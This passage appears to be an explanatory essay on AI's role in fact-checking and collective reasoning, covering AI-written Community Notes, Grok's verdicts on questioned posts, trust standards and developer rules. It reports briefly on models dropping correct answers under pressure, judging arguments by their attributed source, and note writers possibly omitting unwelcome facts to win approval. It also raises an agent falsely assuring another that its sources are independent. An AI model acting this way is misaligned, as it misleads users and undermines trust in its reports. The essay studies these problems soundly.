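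By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than before AI writers started. In June 2026 a single system, X's own Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes X showed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people, so each covered posts that the other missed.

Raters also like AI notes. In the seven months to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes as more helpful on average, though the advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters.

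These three studies measure approval. X trains the Community Writer on notes people found helpful, and the system withdraws notes whose early ratings suggest they will fail. The writer therefore learns to satisfy both camps. This usually requires accuracy, but leaving out an unwelcome fact could also win approval. Experts could test for such omissions by checking a random sample of AI and human notes without knowing who wrote them.

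AI has also shifted the shortage from note writers to raters. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes grew 1.59 times between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. AI can write a note within minutes, but R Street found that reaching a verdict then took about as long for AI notes as for human ones, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours respectively.

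Another objection, from the news site Indicator, is that power over the notes is passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". The company behind X also now writes more than half of the displayed notes. Human raters can still reject them, but can only rate notes that have been proposed.

### Doubts about true posts

Community Notes can correct a false claim but cannot display a note confirming that a post is true. Wack and Warren (2026) show in *Fact-check?* how often people want such confirmation. They collected 47,899 replies in which X users asked Grok whether a post was true. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true.

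Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a visible note. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, but X's rules kept all of them hidden. X says it plans to allow such notes. Until it does, a genuine rain warning that Carl calls a fake can't display a note confirming it. Contributors could attach a note to Carl's own post, but people who see only the warning and its doubting replies would miss it.

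The 51.4% figure depends on how reliable Grok's judgement is. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Grok therefore seems to do about as well as a professional on this measure, but the low agreement among professionals suggests that such questions are hard for anyone to settle. Grok also named or linked a source in only 30.4% of its answers, so most users who asked received a verdict they couldn't trace.

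### Forethought's five designs

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) imagines what such tools could become. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes five.

| Design | What it would do | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Show context beside misleading content anywhere online | Running on X, with similar systems on some other platforms |
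| Rhetoric highlighting | Mark loaded language, selective quotation and misused citations | Early versions of the assessment, not yet part of ordinary reading |
| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises | Early prototypes |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for bias, sycophancy, calibration and manipulation, and publish rankings | Separate tests of several of these traits |
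| Provenance tracing | Follow any claim back through its citations to the original data | Some components, but no complete system |

Of the five, only the notes have had a large public trial, and that was on individual platforms. *Community Notes Across Platforms* explores one way to extend them, by finding Bluesky posts that repeat claims corrected on X. Some of those posts appeared before the correction, so they would need a note added afterwards.

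Rhetoric highlighting would be costly for one reader. In Forethought's example, a person reads 600 sentences in an hour, and each sentence takes five AI calls of 1,000 tokens each. Those 3 million tokens would have cost at least $1, and perhaps hundreds of dollars, at 2025 prices. Publishers could spread the cost over many readers.

False alarms may be harder to deal with. Suppose five of an article's 100 sentences are misleading, and the tool catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag four sentences correctly and about five wrongly, so more than half its warnings will be mistaken. If a tool made more of these mistakes with one side's articles, it would cast doubt selectively, like a critic who looks for flaws only in unwelcome studies.

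Reliability tracking has a similar weakness. Somebody has to decide whether a past claim was true, and Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. But if Alice and Bob choose different sources, the tool could rate the same politician as reliable for her and unreliable for him, which would deepen the fragmentation it was meant to reduce. Forethought also expects unreliable people to attack the ratings and perhaps set up rival tools.

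Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from, much as a signature on a recording shows where the file came from. But errors accumulate along a chain of citations. An AI system that follows each link correctly 95% of the time will get all of a five-link chain right only 77% of the time, so readers would need to be able to open each link themselves.

### When checking lowers belief in the truth

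Measures against misinformation may also make people doubt accurate information. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation and news coverage about misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They compared the usual versions with three alternatives. The interventions lowered belief in false claims but also made true claims seem less credible.

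*How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes an experiment in which a general warning lowered belief in both true and false headlines, although another study found that general warnings had no effect.

People can become more sceptical overall and still get better at telling true from false. Suppose a campaign lowers average belief in false stories from 0.40 to 0.30 and in true stories from 0.70 to 0.65. The gap between the two widens from 0.30 to 0.35, so people have become more discerning.

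Whether they are better off depends on how many of the stories they read are false. If 95 of the next 100 stories are true, the campaign lowers belief in each of the five false stories by 0.10 and in each of the 95 true ones by 0.05, for a total gain of 0.5 and a total loss of 4.75. With these numbers, the campaign does more good than harm only if more than a third of the stories are false. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but believing one false story about a medicine could do more harm than doubting many true stories.

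A later experiment suggests that the side effect is avoidable. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested briefings about the tactics that misleading sources use. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in false claims was 3.03 without a briefing and 2.80 with the full one, while belief in true claims stayed at about 5.08. The statistical test ruled out a fall in belief in true claims of more than about 0.22 points, but not a smaller fall, which could be almost as large as the 0.23-point drop in belief in false claims.

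The two results are compatible, because a briefing on specific tactics shows people what to look for, whereas news about the spread of misinformation may mainly make them suspicious. Confirming true claims could also help. Wack and Warren cite evidence that doing so strengthens belief in accurate information, yet these confirmations make up only 11% of PolitiFact's fact-checks and 29% of Snopes's.

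### Standards for trustworthy AI systems

Other readers usually can't correct an AI system's answers in a private conversation, so much depends on how the system behaves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google, proposes standards in three parts.

The part on trustworthy agents requires competence, falsifiability and good conduct. A competent system can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and recognises when experts agree despite a loud fringe. Falsifiability means others can find out if the system is wrong. The system should show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would overturn its conclusion. This last requirement resembles the test of honest doubt, but applies to someone making a claim instead of someone questioning it. Good conduct includes being truthful, admitting the limits of one's knowledge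 and revising one's views in response to evidence.

Alignment with human epistemic goals is harder to define, because those goals conflict. A student may want a finished essay tonight but also want to learn to write. The paper suggests that, if the student wishes, the system could ask what she thinks of her structure before offering to write the essay. Society's interests can also differ from a user's. Someone curious about the flat-Earth theory may want a full account of its arguments, which could make the theory look more respectable than it is. The paper suggests that the system add the scientific context by default and then leave the choice to the user. The system would still refuse some requests outright, such as those for content that incites violence.

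The rest of the proposal concerns supporting institutions. AI agents would carry verifiable credentials that identify their owner and model, and would log their exchanges in a standard format. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of material vetted by people. The public would help decide what level of error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine and law.

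The proposal depends on explanations that may not be available. A model's written reasoning can be a plausible story made up after the fact, so an audit trail could look complete and still omit what produced the answer. Readers may skip a long explanation, or trust the answer more just because it has one. Credentials and logs could also help governments or companies watch people. The paper acknowledges all these problems and leaves most of them to future research.

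### When the speaker should matter

A standard of conduct also has to cover how an AI system treats the source of an argument. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems rated the strength of identical arguments attributed to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument based on national security an average of 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. An argument based on civil rights received 0.72 and 0.74 with the same attributions. A fixed preference for one group can't explain this, because the gap appeared for only one of the arguments. Some of the written evaluations suggest that the models marked an argument down when it didn't fit the supposed author.

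Loi argues that ignoring sources altogether works as a remedy for a proof, which anyone can inspect, but discards useful information when people must take someone's word. Carl sells more ice cream when everyone stays outdoors, so he has a reason to keep quiet about rain. If he forecasts rain before 40% of wet afternoons and only 2% of dry ones, his forecast has a likelihood ratio of 20 and should raise Alice's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.95. But if he points to a radar image that she can read for herself, knowing that it was Carl who pointed to it gives her no further evidence.

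Loi therefore wants systems to assess three things separately: how good the argument is, how credible its source is, and whether the source really made it. If CODEPINK seems unlikely to have written the national-security argument, that is a reason to doubt the label, but it doesn't weaken the reasoning.

This is part of a larger choice between two kinds of "epistemic constitution", a set of explicit rules for how AI systems form and express beliefs. A Platonic constitution sets a central standard of correct reasoning and treats departures from it as errors. A Liberal one, which Loi prefers, sets procedures that people who want to inquire together could not reasonably reject. Its eight principles are:

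- showing the reasons and evidence behind a judgement;
- giving extra weight to testimony that really costs the speaker something;
- answering challenges with reasons;
- revising in response to reasons and not to pressure alone;
- expressing the right amount of confidence;
- showing where claims come from;
- representing disagreements fairly;
- giving the same judgement however someone frames the question.

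The Google proposal overlaps with much of this list but puts more weight on institutions outside the model. Loi focuses on how the model reasons and leaves those institutions to later work.

### Developers' rules and what models do

Some developers already publish rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out white lies and false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally keep its own opinions to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. It should also protect people's ability to reason and reach their own conclusions.

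OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to mislead users by making false statements or leaving out important facts. The models should have no agenda of their own, describe the significant views on a contested question fairly, and help users make their own decisions. The Spec also says that the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question.

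These documents state what the companies intend. Outsiders can use them to identify specific failures, but following them takes judgement, particularly about when the evidence is clear enough to stop giving opposing views balanced treatment. Two developers could adopt the same wording and decide this differently.

Only tests can show how models behave. In the tests of resistance to pressure described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave up many correct answers when users challenged them without evidence. Sonnet 4.5 came out before Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, so its results can't be used to judge whether that document works. In Loi's experiment, the newer models Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol both showed source effects that depended on the argument. This doesn't clearly breach either company's rules, because the strength of an argument is a matter of judgement, not fact. To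 test a published rule fairly, testers would turn it into paired questions before anyone sees the results. For OpenAI's rule on phrasing, they could ask for the same fact in neutral, hopeful and hostile wording, and count how often the facts in the answer changed.

Tests of one model at a time can miss harm that occurs between participants. A 2026 proposal, adversarial social epistemology, would audit breaches of trust. Suppose, for example, that Bob's AI agent tells Alice's that three independent sources confirm a forecast, when all three copied the same page. Every statement on the page may be accurate, but Alice's agent has relied on a false assurance that the sources were independent. An auditor with the logs could trace the three sources, find out whether Bob's agent knew they were copies, and see which decisions relied on them. The audit should treat a mistake differently from a deception,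 or agents may learn to say less about their sources.

### Who decides what counts as truth-seeking

Any company can say that its model seeks the truth, and few users could test that claim for themselves. Without common standards, people who trust rival chatbots could each cite tests from their own chatbot's developer. Common standards would let people compare developers' claims. They would also give developers a target, since Forethought expects developers to improve what others can measure.

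One objection to a central arbiter is that it will sometimes be wrong. If every system must follow its rulings, they will all repeat its mistakes, and no independent system will be left to expose them. Another is that governments and companies would have strong reasons to try to control it. Loi adds that nobody can write down in advance how much weight each source deserves, because how much someone stands to lose by speaking against their own side depends on the situation.

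Loi's alternative still needs judges, because someone must decide whether an objection to a rule is reasonable. People who reject the whole scheme may say that they were not consulted. But a ruling on whether a system showed its sources is easier to contest than one on which conclusion it should have reached.

An American executive order shows how the two can be hard to tell apart. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such dogmas.

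Most of the truth-seeking principle could appear in either company's rules. But the order names one side's ideas as dogma, and the government decides whether a vendor has complied. A vendor unsure how officials will judge an answer has a commercial reason to give the one they would prefer. In its defence, the order covers only what the government buys, and any buyer may set requirements. It also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing information such as their system prompts and evaluations, which would help outsiders too.

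In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that turned the principles into contract requirements and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order's practical effect therefore depends on how agencies enforce those contracts.

Organisations with different political leanings could apply a common standard to AI models without relying on a single judge. They could agree on a public set of paired questions, such as two about scandals that are identical except for the party involved, and each run the test themselves. If a model treated the two parties differently, all of them could see it. A model could still pass by being equally wrong about both parties, so the organisations would also need questions with answers that they all accept.

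### Two objections to one study

Suppose the neighbours are deciding whether to let an AI system write notes on their online forum, and Bob cites Li and Bakker's experiment in favour.

Alice objects that the comparison may be unfair. 66% of the human notes appeared before the AI notes on the same posts, so different people may have rated the two kinds. She says she will accept the result if AI notes still score higher among people who rated every note on a post.

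Carl, whose optimistic forecasts would attract many notes, objects that nobody can trust ratings from anonymous strangers. He wants the forum to wait for better research.

Alice has said what would settle her doubt, and Li and Bakker had already run that check. Across 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. If her doubt is honest, she should now say that they have answered it. Once she has, she can fairly raise the new objection that raters could have learned something from a human note before they read the AI one, since nobody knows the order in which they saw them.

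The neighbours should ask Carl what research would be good enough. He might suggest that fact-checkers examine a random sample of notes without knowing who wrote them. His objection would then be stronger than Alice's, because the study's ratings measure approval rather than accuracy. If he instead says that fact-checkers are biased too and can't name any evidence he would accept, the neighbours have no reason to wait for him. They can also ask whether he distrusts human notes, which the same strangers rated. If he doesn't, he is applying his standard to only one side.

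An AI assistant advising the neighbours should judge Carl's argument separately from his motive. His interest in the outcome is a reason to check whether he has left anything out, but it doesn't make him wrong about ratings. The assistant could propose a trial that tests the sound part of his objection and limits the delay. Everyone would first agree how many errors would end the trial. The forum would then run AI notes for a month, and two neighbours who usually disagree would check fifty of them against their sources.
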